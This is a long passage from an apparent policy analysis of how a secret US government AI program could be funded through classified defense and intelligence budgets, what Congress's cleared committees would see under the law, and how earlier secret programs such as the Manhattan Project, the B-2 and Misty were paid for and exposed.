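| Five-year total | $42.5B | $41.2B | $65.0B |
| Year 1 as a share of the FY2027 classified research request | 66% | 17% | 22% |

Renting cuts the first year's cost by two-thirds but costs much more over five years. An owner spends $12.1 billion a year less than a renter after the initial purchase, and so recovers the $38 billion purchase price in just over three years. The advantage of owning shrinks once the chips wear out, because replacing the servers and networks would cost about $24 billion.

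Buying in stages looks like the best compromise for a program that can start small. It should also satisfy the federal rule about paying upfront for usable pieces of a project, because a 250 MW section of a data center can work by itself. But the program wouldn't have the full gigawatt until the fourth year, when its first chips would be getting old.

The 2026 lab would need more than a gigawatt of capacity, and building it all at once would cost 97% to 123% of the whole classified research request.

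Congress may object to funding a program before it needs the money. According to the Congressional Research Service, House appropriators proposed $0.32 billion of the $0.84 billion requested for a new Army combat vehicle, saying the funds were "early to need". Officials who asked for the full $38 billion before they had a site or a power supply could face the same objection.

The type of account also matters, because the money for a large chip purchase would normally come from procurement funds. The FY2027 request includes $27.9 billion of classified money for the Air Force and Space Force outside research, slightly less than the $28.6 billion in FY2026. A data center's servers and networks alone would cost 86% of that.

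The Pentagon seems to have followed similar reasoning with its unclassified AI request. Its acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, said it was seeking reconciliation money to fund things that were "kind of a one-time plus up" and to have more choice about when to sign contracts. Such money suits a data center, whereas the classified research request consists entirely of annual money, which is better suited to rent and salaries.

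### Would an increase give a program away?

If officials didn't want to cut anything, they could ask Congress for more money and hope that outsiders wouldn't guess the purpose. The FY2027 request, which would increase classified research funding by $21.5 billion, is a useful test of how much outsiders can learn. There is no public evidence that any of the increase is for AI.

Machi reported in *Fiscal 2027 Request Positions Space Force To Ramp Up R&D Portfolio* that the Space Force's classified research budget would triple. The Manchester Times' *Military spy budget surges 49%, details secret* reported that taxpayers could not see what was behind the growth in military intelligence spending.

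They could also see that the Space Force would get $10.8 billion of the increase in classified research, the Air Force $9.7 billion, and the rest of the Pentagon only about $1 billion.

Brigadier General Christopher Fernengel, the Space Force's director of plans and programs, said that a substantial portion of the service's classified money was for space control, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Space Force Targets Launch Surge And Space Control Growth* (2026). Space control means protecting American satellites and being able to interfere with an enemy's. At a hearing in April, the service's top general had named it the first priority.

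The National Security Space Association, an industry group, went further than the general. It counted $21.6 billion for space control in the request, of which about $19.4 billion was classified or "opaque", according to Defense Daily's *Space Control Budget More Than Doubles*. Aviation Week puts all of the Space Force's classified funding at nearly $19 billion. The association therefore seems to have treated practically all of the classified money as space control, though outsiders can't check its claim or the general's.

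The Space Force is working with the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) on satellites that track moving targets on the ground and in the air. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the technical details are classified, as is any contribution from the NRO. An outsider adding up the cost of the effort would therefore miss an unknown part of it.

The Air Force's $9.7 billion has no comparable explanation. Pass-through funding would rise by about $4 billion, which might account for some of it.

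Parts of the increase may also have had no single cause. Todd Harrison, a defense budget expert at the American Enterprise Institute, argues that the White House chose the $1.5 trillion total first and told the Pentagon, fairly late, to build a request to match. The Cipher Brief's *The $1.5 Trillion Defense Budget Without a Strategy* quotes him calling it a "budget-driven budget". If he is right, many programs probably grew at once because there was money to allocate, and a jump in a classified line is weaker evidence of a big new project than it would be in a normal year.

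The request still sets an upper limit on the AI spending that growth in classified research could have covered. The 2026 lab would cost $25 billion a year, more than the whole increase, so officials could not have paid for it from that growth alone. The 2025 lab would have needed a third of the increase, and a follower program 9%.

A new program would be harder to hide in a normal year. Classified research grew by only $1.9 billion between FY2025 and FY2026. A $2 billion follower program would have doubled that growth, but a total of $39.2 billion instead of $37.2 billion would hardly have looked suspicious. The $7 billion program would have raised the growth from 5% to 25%, and reporters would probably have asked about it. They might well have gotten the same kind of answer the Space Force gave this year.

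Even specialists can lose track of large sums in the published budget. The Pentagon originally described the Space Force's FY2026 request as $40.1 billion, but later charts showed about $32 billion for that year. The gap of about $8 billion is larger than the yearly cost of the 2025 lab. Sam Wilson, an analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the Space Force, told the news site SpacePolicyOnline.com that the money was hard to trace (*Space Force Funding Could Be Record High, If Congress Agrees*). He thinks some of it went to the Golden Dome missile defense fund, but he could not fully explain the gap.

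The public can tell from an increase in a classified line that something is happening, and sometimes which service is involved, but rarely what the money is for. The lack of an increase doesn't rule out a new program, because officials may have cut something else to pay for it.

### Which is growing faster?

Rising defense budgets should make it easier to absorb an AI program, because officials can fund it without taking money from existing work. The White House (2026) proposed 28% more in annual defense funding for FY2027, and 44% more for the Pentagon including reconciliation money. The increases are especially large for some services with secret programs. The Department of the Air Force puts the requested growth at 25% for the Air Force and 124% for the Space Force.

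But the cost of staying at the frontier is growing much faster than any of these budgets.

| Budget or cost | Recent yearly growth | FY2027 request compared with FY2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon classified research | 5% | 58% |
| Air Force and Space Force classified programs | 8% | 36% |
| National Intelligence Program | 12%, enacted to requested | 0%, compared with the FY2026 request |
| Military Intelligence Program | 11% | 49%, compared with the FY2026 request |
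| OpenAI's computing spending | About 200% | |
| Anthropic's computing spending | About 300% | |
| Cost of the largest training runs, trend from 2016 to 2024 | About 140% | |
| Computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability | Falls by about 83% | |

The budget growth in the last column reflects one very generous request and may not continue. The Senate Appropriations Committee notes that the military operated under a continuing resolution for all of FY2025, and that the President's FY2026 request kept growth in annual defense spending below inflation.

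The Space Force's plans suggest the same thing. Its FY2028 projection is $69.6 billion, slightly less than the $71.3 billion requested for FY2027, according to Payload's *Deep Dive*. Wilson infers from this that the White House wants to keep the higher level, since the projection doesn't rely on reconciliation money. If so, an AI program could keep the funding it had already won, but it could not count on another big increase to fund its growth.

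How long could a growing program stay within the classified research lines? If its cost is multiplied by *a* each year and the lines are multiplied by *b*, it would use up the whole amount after this many years:

Years = ln(classified research ÷ program cost) ÷ ln(*a* ÷ *b*)

The next table starts from the $58.7 billion request. In the first two scenarios, the program's cost triples each year, as OpenAI's computing spending has. In the third, it grows by 77%, which is the increase from four times Anthropic's third-quarter computing expense to the $69.8 billion that the company has committed to pay over the following 12 months. That rate is probably a low estimate, because Anthropic may buy more.

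| Program | Cost triples, lines grow 5% | Cost triples, lines grow 58% | Cost grows 77%, lines grow 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower program, $2B | 3.2 years | 5.3 years | 6.5 years |
| 2025 lab, $7B | 2.0 years | 3.3 years | 4.1 years |
| 2026 lab, $25B | 0.8 years | 1.3 years | 1.6 years |

In all three scenarios, spending on a secret copy of a 2026 AI lab would exceed the entire classified research budget in under two years. Even if the budget grew 58% every year, which is very unlikely, this would happen only about six months later.

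These scenarios can't continue indefinitely, because companies will eventually run short of money, power or chips. The follower row is less certain than the others because a follower's costs may grow more slowly than a leader's, particularly if it can copy methods the leader has already tested. Anthropic also disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is another reason to doubt that a respectable follower must triple its spending each year.

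The trend reverses for a government that doesn't need to keep up with the leading labs. Suppose an agency wants a model as good as the best of 2026, trained on its own secret data, and would be satisfied with it for several years. If algorithms keep improving at their recent rate, the agency could wait until the training run cost less than many of its routine purchases, though by then the leading labs would have much better models.

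## Who in Congress would see the money?

The cleared committees would normally find out about any AI program costing $200 million or more. Federal law requires officials to tell them about new secret programs, and the committees' own rules require approval to move much smaller sums. Most other members of Congress would see nothing unusual. If the Secretary of Defense waived the usual reports, the details might reach only eight to twelve people.

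The committees may know much less about what such a program does than about what it costs. They have also had trouble tracking money from reconciliation laws, since Congress can provide that money before the Pentagon explains its spending plans.

### From the request to the spending reports

Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA) wants $1 billion for an AI project in the next National Intelligence Program (NIP) budget. Intelligence officials would explain the project in the classified Congressional Budget Justification Books. The intelligence committees receive these books with a summary of performance and finances, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Military Intelligence Program (MIP) has its own justification books.

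The intelligence and armed services committees then decide what to authorize, and the appropriations committees decide how much money to provide. They put their decisions about secret programs in classified annexes. The public explanatory statement in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026* covers changes to the Pentagon's classified programs in one sentence that refers readers to the annex.

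The annexes seem to divide the money much more finely than the public tables. The statement defines a "program, project, and activity" as the most specific item listed in the act, the public budget tables or the classified annexes. Congress wrote that definition for automatic budget cuts, but the definition would make little sense if the annexes gave only one figure for each classified line.

House members outside the intelligence committee can usually read the annex to the intelligence bill in a secure room after signing a secrecy oath. But they would have to know there was something worth looking for, and they could not discuss it openly afterward.

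Once the money is available, the Pentagon reports to the committees on changes to each line every quarter for procurement and research, but only once a year for operation and maintenance. The committees could therefore learn about extra money for chips within a few months, while extra money for rented computing might not appear in a report for a year.

| Step | What the cleared committees get | What everyone else gets |
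|---|---|---|
| The President's request | Classified justification books | Intelligence totals and unexplained lines |
| Authorization and appropriation | Classified annexes | The same lines, with any new amounts |
| Changes during the year | Requests for approval, which go to committee leaders | Some of the changes, after the Pentagon has made them |
| After the year begins | Quarterly or yearly reports | Updated totals in a later budget |

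The committees have to follow several budgets at once. According to the Congressional Research Service, at least four fiscal years' budgets are in progress at any time, because officials plan one year's budget while spending another year's money.

### The law on special access programs

Officials who wanted more secrecy than an ordinary classified budget line provides could make the AI project a special access program. Title 10 of the U.S. Code sets out what the Pentagon must tell the "defense committees" about these programs. The term covers both chambers' armed services committees, appropriations committees and defense appropriations subcommittees, but not their intelligence committees.

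The law requires a yearly report on every special access program in the President's request. The report includes a "brief description" of each program, its main milestones, its actual cost in every past year, and its estimated cost for the current year, the requested year and the four years after that. It therefore gives much more detail about cost than about purpose. An AI lab might appear as a program for "advanced data analysis", but the committees would still see its cost rising toward $10 billion a year.

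A second yearly report covers new programs. It must justify the special secrecy, estimate the total cost and identify existing programs with a similar technology or mission. Identifying similar programs could help staff notice if two agencies were building the same kind of model.

However, Congress has let both requirements lapse. A note in the U.S. Code's *Title 10* lists both reports among those the Pentagon no longer had to send after December 31, 2021. The Pentagon may still send them, but the law doesn't seem to require it. The lapse is easy to miss because the old wording still appears in an August 2026 copy of the U.S. Code's *Special access programs* section.

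The Pentagon may not begin a special access program until it has notified the defense committees and waited 30 days, even in an emergency.

The rules are looser for programs under "alternative compensatory control measures", another way of restricting access to secret work. The Secretary can start one of these programs immediately if waiting would do exceptionally grave damage to national security, but must tell the committees within 10 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Programs Managed Under Alternative Compensatory Control Measures* (2026). However, the yearly reports on these programs are not on the list of expired reports.

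The Secretary can waive the reporting rules only case by case, after deciding that including the information would harm national security. The Federation of American Scientists counts eight people who would still hear about a waived program, which matches the number of leaders of the four full committees. Adding the leaders of the two subcommittees would make twelve, or fewer if someone held two of the posts.

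The power to waive reports doesn't extend to the 30-day notice. Read literally, the law requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees even about a new waived program. But it doesn't specify what the notice must contain, so a code name and a date might be enough.

In December 2021, Congress also barred the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence from limiting the defense committees' access to classified programs within their jurisdiction, explicitly including special access programs. Congress left the waiver in place, and it is unclear how the two provisions interact. If a Secretary cited the waiver to keep most members away from an AI lab, a committee could cite the newer ban to demand access.

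The lab would face similar requirements outside the Pentagon. Other departments with special access programs must report on them by February 1 each year under the U.S. Code's *Reports relating to certain special access programs and similar programs*. For parts of the government without a reporting law of their own, the U.S. Code requires 30 days' notice to congressional leaders and forbids any spending on a secret program until the head of the office has briefed them.

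### The law on intelligence money

The National Security Act sets additional rules for intelligence agencies. The President must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including important ones that agencies are planning, and must promptly report any illegal ones.

The President can limit notice to eight congressional leaders for the most sensitive covert actions, which are operations to influence events abroad without revealing the US role. Training an AI model would not normally be a covert action, even if an agency later used the model in one, so the President probably could not use this exception to hide an AI lab from the rest of the intelligence committees.

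Title 50 of the U.S. Code also limits how intelligence agencies can spend appropriated money. In most cases, Congress must have "specifically authorized" the money for the activity it funds. This normally means that the agency identified the activity and the amount in a formal budget request, and Congress then authorized and appropriated the money. Congress can also add an activity that the President didn't request.

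The CIA can also draw on a contingency reserve after notifying the committees. Any intelligence agency may spend money that Congress authorized for something else, if the new activity has a higher priority and the agency notifies the intelligence and appropriations committees.

The legal test for such a change has become easier to pass. Before 2010, the agency had to show that the need was unforeseen. Now the change can qualify if it meets an emergent need, improves a program's effectiveness or increases efficiency. An agency could plausibly argue that almost any useful AI project meets this test, so the notice to Congress is the more important safeguard. The agency cannot make such a change to pay for an activity that Congress has refused to fund.

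Agencies can sometimes buy services from each other, so a spy agency might pay for computing in another department's data center without running the center. It would still have to keep the intelligence committees informed about what it was doing there.

Congress can authorize intelligence spending with very little debate. For several years after FY2005, it passed no annual intelligence authorization act. Instead, a one-sentence provision in the defense appropriations acts satisfied the legal requirement for authorization (Best 2009, *Intelligence Authorization Legislation*). Some observers thought this weakened oversight.

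But a catch-all sentence approving intelligence activities provides only the authorization. The agency must still have identified the activity and the amount in its budget request. If officials left an AI lab out of the justification books, the catch-all sentence would not make spending on it legal. Congress resumed passing intelligence authorization acts in 2010.

The Director of National Intelligence can move money between agencies, but the 2004 law that created the post limits this power. Without the consent of an agency's head, the amount the Director takes from that agency in a year must be under $150 million and under 5% of its NIP money. The $150 million limit is the tighter one for any agency with more than $3 billion in NIP money. The Director could not take $200 million from the NSA for a training run if its head objected, but could take $100 million each from the NSA and the National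 Reconnaissance Office. The law also requires approval from the White House budget office and notice to Congress.

### Moving money during the year

Officials could leave an AI program out of the Pentagon's annual request and try to shift money to it later. For FY2026, they generally need the committees' approval once the changes to a budget line add up to more than $15 million, even if each change is smaller. For procurement and research lines smaller than $75 million, the threshold is 20% of the line.

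The chair and senior minority member of each armed services and appropriations committee must approve these requests, according to the Congressional Research Service, but Congress doesn't vote on them. The same members must also approve the creation of any new program, regardless of its cost.

Moving money between accounts, such as from procurement to research, requires transfer authority, which Congress limits each year. In FY2020, the Pentagon moved $3.8 billion for barriers on the Mexican border. That was 63% of the combined limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Transfer and Reprogramming Authorities*, so the limit was about $6 billion. The table below applies the FY2020 limit and the current thresholds to three AI programs.

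| Test | $200 million training run | $1 billion chip purchase | $10 billion program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size compared with the $15 million threshold | 13 times | 67 times | 667 times |
| Number of lines needed to stay within the threshold | 14 | 67 | 667 |
| Share of a $6 billion transfer limit | 3% | 17% | 167% |
| Size compared with the intelligence director's $150 million limit | 1.3 times | 6.7 times | 67 times |

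The threshold applies both to money taken from a budget line and to money added to one, so to keep even the training run within it, officials would have to take money from at least 14 lines and add it to at least 14 others. They would then have to explain why 14 separate programs were paying for the same training run.

The $1 billion purchase would need approval from committee leaders but would fit well within the transfer limit. The $10 billion program would exceed that limit even if the Pentagon made no other transfers that year, so it would almost certainly have to be in a budget request from the beginning.

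The administration reportedly shifted $800 million to buy computing for the spy agencies, which is 53 times the Pentagon threshold. If the money came from ordinary Pentagon funds, the shift should have required approval from the leaders of four committees. If it was intelligence money that Congress had authorized for something else, the intelligence and appropriations committees should have received notice.

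The published threshold has an important weakness because it applies to whole budget lines. Moving $200 million between projects inside the Air Force's $29.1 billion classified research line would not change the line's total. The classified annex may limit such changes, but the public can't see those limits. Officials would need approval to create a new program, but they might argue that the training run was part of an AI project Congress had already funded. Moving money within a line is probably the easiest way to pay for a single run without attracting much attention.

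The Pentagon also began FY2026 with $382.4 billion that it had not yet committed to contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is enough to pay for any of these programs many times over, but the Pentagon could use the money only for the purposes set out in the laws that provided it.

New programs face another obstacle when Congress doesn't finish its annual spending bills. In FY2025, the Pentagon operated under a year-long stopgap law. It could use that law's money to start a new project only if the House or Senate defense bill had provided for the project, according to the Department of Defense's *FY 2025 Budget Execution Flexibilities Memo*. A secret AI lab would therefore have needed support from appropriators in at least one chamber.

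### Why reconciliation money is harder to follow

In an ordinary year, the committees can change the amount for each budget line before Congress provides the money. Under the 2025 reconciliation law, Public Law 119-21, the Pentagon itself divided much of its $156.2 billion among the budget lines and reported its decisions to Congress in a spending plan.

The plan was still incomplete when the appropriations committees wrote the FY2026 act. They added a column for reconciliation money to their tables but could fill in only the amounts from the first part of the plan. They put the rest in brackets to mark money they expected but had not yet received a detailed plan for.

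Golden Dome, the missile defense program, is the best example of the problem. The reconciliation law provided $23 billion for it, more than twice the cost of the $10 billion AI program, but the Pentagon chose not to give the committees complete budget details. The House and Senate defense appropriations subcommittees concluded that they could not effectively assess the money available for particular parts of the program, even though their members can see classified budgets. A large budget therefore doesn't guarantee that the committees will get the information they need.

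The committees responded by ordering a line-by-line spending plan within 60 days of the FY2026 act, followed by quarterly updates. They also ordered a separate annual budget volume on Golden Dome, starting with FY2028. These orders might restore much of their control, but Congress had already provided the $23 billion.

Differences between the Pentagon's FY2026 request and the reconciliation law also disrupted its budget planning, leaving $26.6 billion in shortfalls. Congress gave defense an extra $8.4 billion that year, which was too little to cover most of them.

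A reconciliation law could fund AI in the same way. The Pentagon has requested its $46.0 billion AI computing program this way, and the appropriators might not learn until later how much of the money was for training models. Reconciliation also weakens the minority party, because the Senate can pass such a law with a simple majority. Because the law itself is public, it would do little to hide that a program exists, but it would be much more effective at postponing questions about the details.

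### How closely can the committees look?

Critics argue that Congress lacks the staff and expertise to oversee secret AI. Just Security, a website on national security law, describes a "double black box" in which classification hides the government's decisions, and even the users of an AI system may not understand how it reaches its conclusions. Thin staffing and party politics make both problems worse.

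This argument is mostly about how agencies use AI, not whether Congress notices the spending. A committee could know exactly what a model cost and still be unable to judge whether it was safe or useful. The article suggests a permanent joint committee on AI with its own expert staff. It also proposes a law on high-risk national security AI, modeled on the covert action rules.

The Congressional Research Service questions whether members and staff have enough time and access to review the Pentagon's classified funding. A government commission on defense budgeting recommended "classified enclaves" for sharing budget requests, transfers and spending records at every level of secrecy. This suggests that staff can't always get these records easily, even when the rules allow it.

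The opposing argument is that large sums attract attention. If ten staff members divided the $58.7 billion classified research request and each reviewed 30 projects, a $200 million training project would be about average, but a $10 billion program would be about 50 times the average.

Officials whose programs lost money to AI would also have reason to complain. If the money came from satellites, for example, the managers of the satellite program already talk to the same committees. Appropriators also look for money to fund their own priorities, and a costly program with a vague description is an obvious place to find it. The committees sometimes use their power over much smaller sums, as when the House blocked a proposed transfer from the Navy to the E-7 radar aircraft in 2026.

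Cleared members can expose a secret program as well as cut its budget. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in a congressional debate, so they could reveal the program there, although their colleagues could punish them. They could also leak it illegally. Officials planning a controversial AI program would have to consider that every additional person they told might object strongly enough to expose it.

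The argument that size attracts attention seems stronger for large programs. Golden Dome is a good objection, but the committees knew about the $23 billion and were complaining that they lacked details. The critics have a better case about a program costing a few hundred million dollars, which could plausibly go through a full budget cycle as one short entry that nobody had time to question.

### Attempts to end pass-through funding

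Critics also call oversight weak because of pass-through funding. In 2018, the Senate Armed Services Committee objected that the Air Force could not change or manage this part of its own budget. The committee said the arrangement gave a "misleading picture" of what the Air Force was investing, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The committee's bill would have moved the money to the Pentagon's defense-wide accounts, starting with the FY2020 request. The first Trump administration said the change needed more study because of its possible effects on national security. The Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon's comptroller also wrote to Congress about it. The House bill did not include the change, and negotiators left it out of the final law.

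Other members tried again with the Air Force Budget Transparency Act of 2020, the Defense Budget Transparency Act of 2022 and two amendments to the FY2023 defense bill. Bills in 2018 and 2019 would have revealed more about how much each intelligence agency receives. The money remains in the Air Force budget. Some observers doubt that the military services have much incentive to propose a change themselves.

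Moving the money would help the public and Congress at large more than the cleared committees. Outsiders could more easily tell whether an increase was for the Air Force's own programs or for other agencies, but they still wouldn't know what it paid for. The cleared committees can already get that information from classified documents, so the failed bills are fairly weak evidence that an agency could hide an AI lab from them.

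### Inspectors general, auditors and whistleblowers

Inspectors general investigate the agencies they work in, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the government for Congress. In the 1970s, the Church Committee recommended that Congress ask GAO's predecessor for full audits of the intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service still lists more GAO audits and inspector general reviews as options for overseeing classified money.

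These investigators could be very useful after a program starts, because they can compare its description with its contracts and bills. They are less likely to prevent a program from starting. They need access to the program and a reason to look at it.

An employee could supply that reason. The U.S. Code requires certain secrecy agreements to allow disclosures to Congress and to officials authorized to receive reports of lawbreaking. An engineer who suspected that nobody had told Congress about an AI project could therefore raise the matter without going to a journalist. But the engineer might not know whether the right committee leaders had already heard about it, particularly if the project was a waived program.

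### When secrecy becomes illegal

Officials can legally keep an AI program secret from the public and most of Congress, but keeping it secret from everyone in Congress would be very hard to do legally.

| What officials do | Is it allowed? |
|---|---|
| Fund a program through an unexplained classified line and tell the cleared committees | Yes |
| Limit a special access program's details to committee leaders under a waiver | Yes, if the Secretary decides that wider disclosure would harm national security |
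| Start a special access program without notifying the defense committees | No |
| Spend intelligence money on an activity that Congress didn't authorize, without notice | No |
| Move $200 million between budget lines without asking | No, under the committees' rules, but it may not break a statute |
| Describe an AI lab as "data processing" in the justification books | Unclear |

The last case would depend on how misleading the description was. The intelligence law requires the agency to identify the activity in its request. "Data processing" might be an acceptable label if the books also explained the project accurately. If officials worded the request to keep the committees from realizing they were funding an AI lab, it would be much harder to argue that the request identified the activity.

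Enforcement is the weakest part of the system. Neither the section on special access programs nor the one on intelligence funding includes a penalty. The more general Antideficiency Act makes knowingly spending money that Congress hasn't provided a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, but no one is known to have been convicted under it. Just Security points out that courts largely defer to the executive branch on national security.

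The dollar thresholds for moving money do not have the same force as a statute. They are in the explanatory statement, which the committees expect the Pentagon to follow. An administration can ignore those expectations, as the border barrier transfers showed. The Pentagon moved that money without the committees' usual approval and classed the move as a "reprogramming action", a category it had not used for such changes since at least FY1999.

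That transfer was public, so Congress could argue about it immediately. If officials secretly broke the rules and succeeded, no one outside would know, so the lack of public cases is little evidence of how often it happens. Congress's most practical punishment is to cut off the money. This would do little about a training run that had already finished, but it could shut down an AI lab that needed several billion dollars again the next year.

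## How were earlier secret programs paid for, and what exposed them?

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 1% of US defense spending in its most expensive year. The same share of today's Pentagon budget would be about $11 billion, more than a leading AI lab spent on development in 2025. The B-2 stealth bomber was on course to take more than twice the Manhattan Project's share when its price became a public controversy in 1989. The Misty spy satellite was much cheaper, but senators complained about it publicly in 2004 after privately trying and failing to cancel it.

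In all three cases, the cost came out through people who already knew it, not through an outsider's reading of the budget tables.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project had cost $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives $2.2 billion for 1942 to 1946. Planners had expected to spend far less. The original estimate, for 1942 to 1944, was about $148 million, and an early wartime memo held by the National Security Archive, a research institute, puts the cost of the whole program at around $400 million.

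In its peak year, the Manhattan Project took 1% of federal spending, or $0.9 billion. Defense accounted for almost nine-tenths of federal spending in 1944 and 1945, so the project took about 1.1% of defense spending. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that spending reached a higher rate, $100 million a month, by mid-1944, but the total was still only $1.2 billion in February 1945, so the project can't have kept up that rate for a full year.

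The production sites for uranium and plutonium, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, accounted for 84% of the Manhattan Project's spending through 1945. The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, accounted for 4%. A secret AI program that owned its data centers would probably also spend far more on chips and buildings than on researchers.

At first the Army paid for the Manhattan Project from general accounts that Congress had already funded. The first $85 million came from construction funds under the Chief of Engineers. Later money came from an account called "Engineer Service-Army", according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, and from another called "Expediting Production". Almost any wartime factory could plausibly have been funded under either name.

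By early 1944, project leaders thought they would need at least $600 million for FY1945. That was too much to fund this way, and they decided they had to tell somebody in Congress. On February 18, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall and Vannevar Bush, the government's senior science adviser, met House Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin. In June, Stimson and Bush briefed four senators: the two party leaders and the two senior members of the subcommittee that handled military appropriations.

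These seven knew more than some later accounts claim. The Congressional Research Service, citing the project's head, General Leslie Groves, and others, describes the leadership as "completely in the dark" when it gave the project a blank check. But according to the National Counterintelligence Center, Stimson told the leaders at the House meeting how much the project had cost and how much more it needed, and Bush described how destructive the weapon was likely to be. The leaders then promised to handle the money in committee so that nobody would reveal its purpose.

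Congress approved $800 million for the Manhattan Project in 1944 under the heading "expediting production." In the Statecraft interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who covers Congress, says she read the floor debates on the bill and found no real discussion of its contents. One senator learned of his briefing by phone an hour before it began and was told not to let even his staff know where he was going.

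The secret was harder to keep from members of Congress who noticed the construction. Senator Harry Truman's committee, which investigated waste in the war effort, wanted to visit the Hanford site, but the War Department refused. Stimson persuaded Truman to drop the matter, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

Albert Engel, a Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, was more persistent. He often inspected military sites for waste and became suspicious of Oak Ridge because the Army wouldn't let him in. By February 1945, he was threatening to demand an investigation. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), Robert Patterson, the War Department's second-ranking official, reported "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress about the project's size and cost. The project employed 120,000 people, and members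 were hearing about it from constituents.

Patterson had just asked a House subcommittee for permission to move other War Department money into the project's account. In closed session, he told the members that the project had spent $1.2 billion, refused to answer several other questions, and met no opposition. Engel was not on that subcommittee. Two friendlier colleagues suggested satisfying him with a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing, roads and factories. Patterson recommended this because the figures would address the rumors of waste without revealing what the factories made.

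Stimson eventually stopped Engel from objecting on the House floor by promising him a visit. In May 1945, Engel and four other appropriators spent two days at Oak Ridge and came back ready to support the next budget request. The public learned of the project that August, when the United States dropped the first bomb on Japan, but Soviet spies had known about it for years.

The Army hid the purpose of the money from almost all of Congress, but only for about three years, and by the end the secret was getting harder to keep. Stimson and Groves had already concluded that more and more members would demand information.

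### Stealth aircraft

The F-117, the first stealth attack plane, shows how long a cheaper program can stay secret. The Air Force bought 59 of them for roughly $6.6 billion, including development, or about $0.5 billion a year over 12 years. The plane first flew in 1981, but the Pentagon didn't acknowledge it until November 1988. By then, secrecy was becoming a nuisance to the Air Force because it had limited pilots to flying at night. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* later gave details of the program's technical troubles, using newly declassified material.

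The B-2 was more than ten times as expensive, at least on paper. Work began in 1981. The government admitted that it was developing a stealth bomber but kept the cost secret and put the money in the Air Force's classified research and procurement budget lines.

The Pentagon told top congressional leaders the cost in early 1986, but only on a classified basis, so they couldn't use it in public debate. Les Aspin, the Democratic chairman of the House Armed Services Committee and a natural ally of the program, complained in April that the secrecy was preventing an informed debate and could endanger the plane. Congress had to decide that year whether to fully back the new plane or buy more B-1s, a conventional bomber with a well-known price.

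In June, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger gave in and released a one-page fact sheet to protect the stealth bomber program from cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Bomber Costs Revealed*. The sheet listed the cost as $36.6 billion in 1981 prices for 132 planes, or $277 million each, only about $12 million more than a B-1.

In May 1989, Aspin wrote to the new Defense Secretary, Dick Cheney, that the stealth bomber's estimated cost had risen by $17 billion in two years to $75 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Aspin Questions Value of Stealth Bomber* reports that he also criticized the Pentagon's "piecemeal approach" to releasing information. By June the estimate was $70.2 billion, which GAO put at $12 billion, or about 21%, above the baseline. Most of the remaining gap between the 1986 and 1989 figures was probably due to inflation. GAO (1990) blamed the cost growth partly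 on the Air Force's decision to start manufacturing before the design was complete.

The B-2's yearly cost may have done the program more damage than its total cost. The program was seeking $7 billion to $8 billion a year in the early 1990s, and the committee's senior Democrat and senior Republican both challenged Cheney about it in July. Spending that much on one weapon in a year seemed close to politically impossible. Cheney replied that the committee was "probably more responsible" than he was for the program's state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Cost of Stealth Bomber*. He had a point, because the government had already put $23 billion into the B-2, as the Los Angeles Times' *Capitol Hill Has ‘Sticker Shock’ Over B-2* reported, and Congress had provided that money year after year.

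The Air Force argued that the B-2's cost was normal. Its secretary, Donald Rice, told Air Force Magazine (1989) that the B-1 and the Minuteman missile had each cost more in their peak years, adjusted for inflation. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bomber's Future Hangs in Balance* (1989) cites Air Force figures showing that the B-2 would take 1.3% of military spending over the years of its purchase, compared with 1.6% for the B-1. If those figures are right, size alone doesn't explain the outcry. Secrecy probably made it worse. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The B-2 Is Still Flying* calls that summer's arguments the first public debates on the bomber since 1981, which meant that many members of Congress were facing the full cost at once.

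As opposition grew, the Air Force released more information, and within eight months it had declassified the bomber's current budget and its expected spending for the next five years, figures it often withheld for much less secret weapons. It also published how much each state would receive, including $25.1 billion for California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Led to Sticker Shock*. Jobs are one of the best arguments for an expensive weapon, but a member of Congress can't easily cite jobs at a factory whose work is secret.

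Despite the disclosures, the Air Force ended up with 21 B-2s instead of the 132 originally planned, at about $2 billion each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Black Bomber Blues*.

### The Misty satellite

Misty grew out of a 1983 decision by the Reagan administration to build satellites that the Soviet Union could not track. *The Spy Satellite So Stealthy that the Senate Couldn't Kill It* (National Security Archive, 2004) excerpts the 2002 book in which the historian Jeffrey Richelson first described the program publicly. The space shuttle Atlantis released the first Misty satellite in March 1990, and four civilian observers in Europe and Canada worked out its orbit. So few people were allowed to know about the program that the CIA engineers had not consulted the Naval Research Laboratory, whose tracking experts might have warned them.

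Cost became an issue with a later generation of the satellite. Priest (2004) reported in The Washington Post that its projected cost had almost doubled, from $5 billion to nearly $9.5 billion. The National Reconnaissance Office, whose hoard of unspent money had angered Congress in the 1990s, had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. *Rocky Spysat Mystery Solved* (2004) quotes a passage from the Post story saying the satellite would probably become the largest single item in a $40 billion intelligence budget.

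The cleared committees knew about the program but disagreed about whether to fund it. Senator Ron Wyden said that the Senate Intelligence Committee had questioned the need for it and its cost for four years, and had voted unanimously to cancel it in each of the last two. The appropriators funded it anyway, with support from the House.

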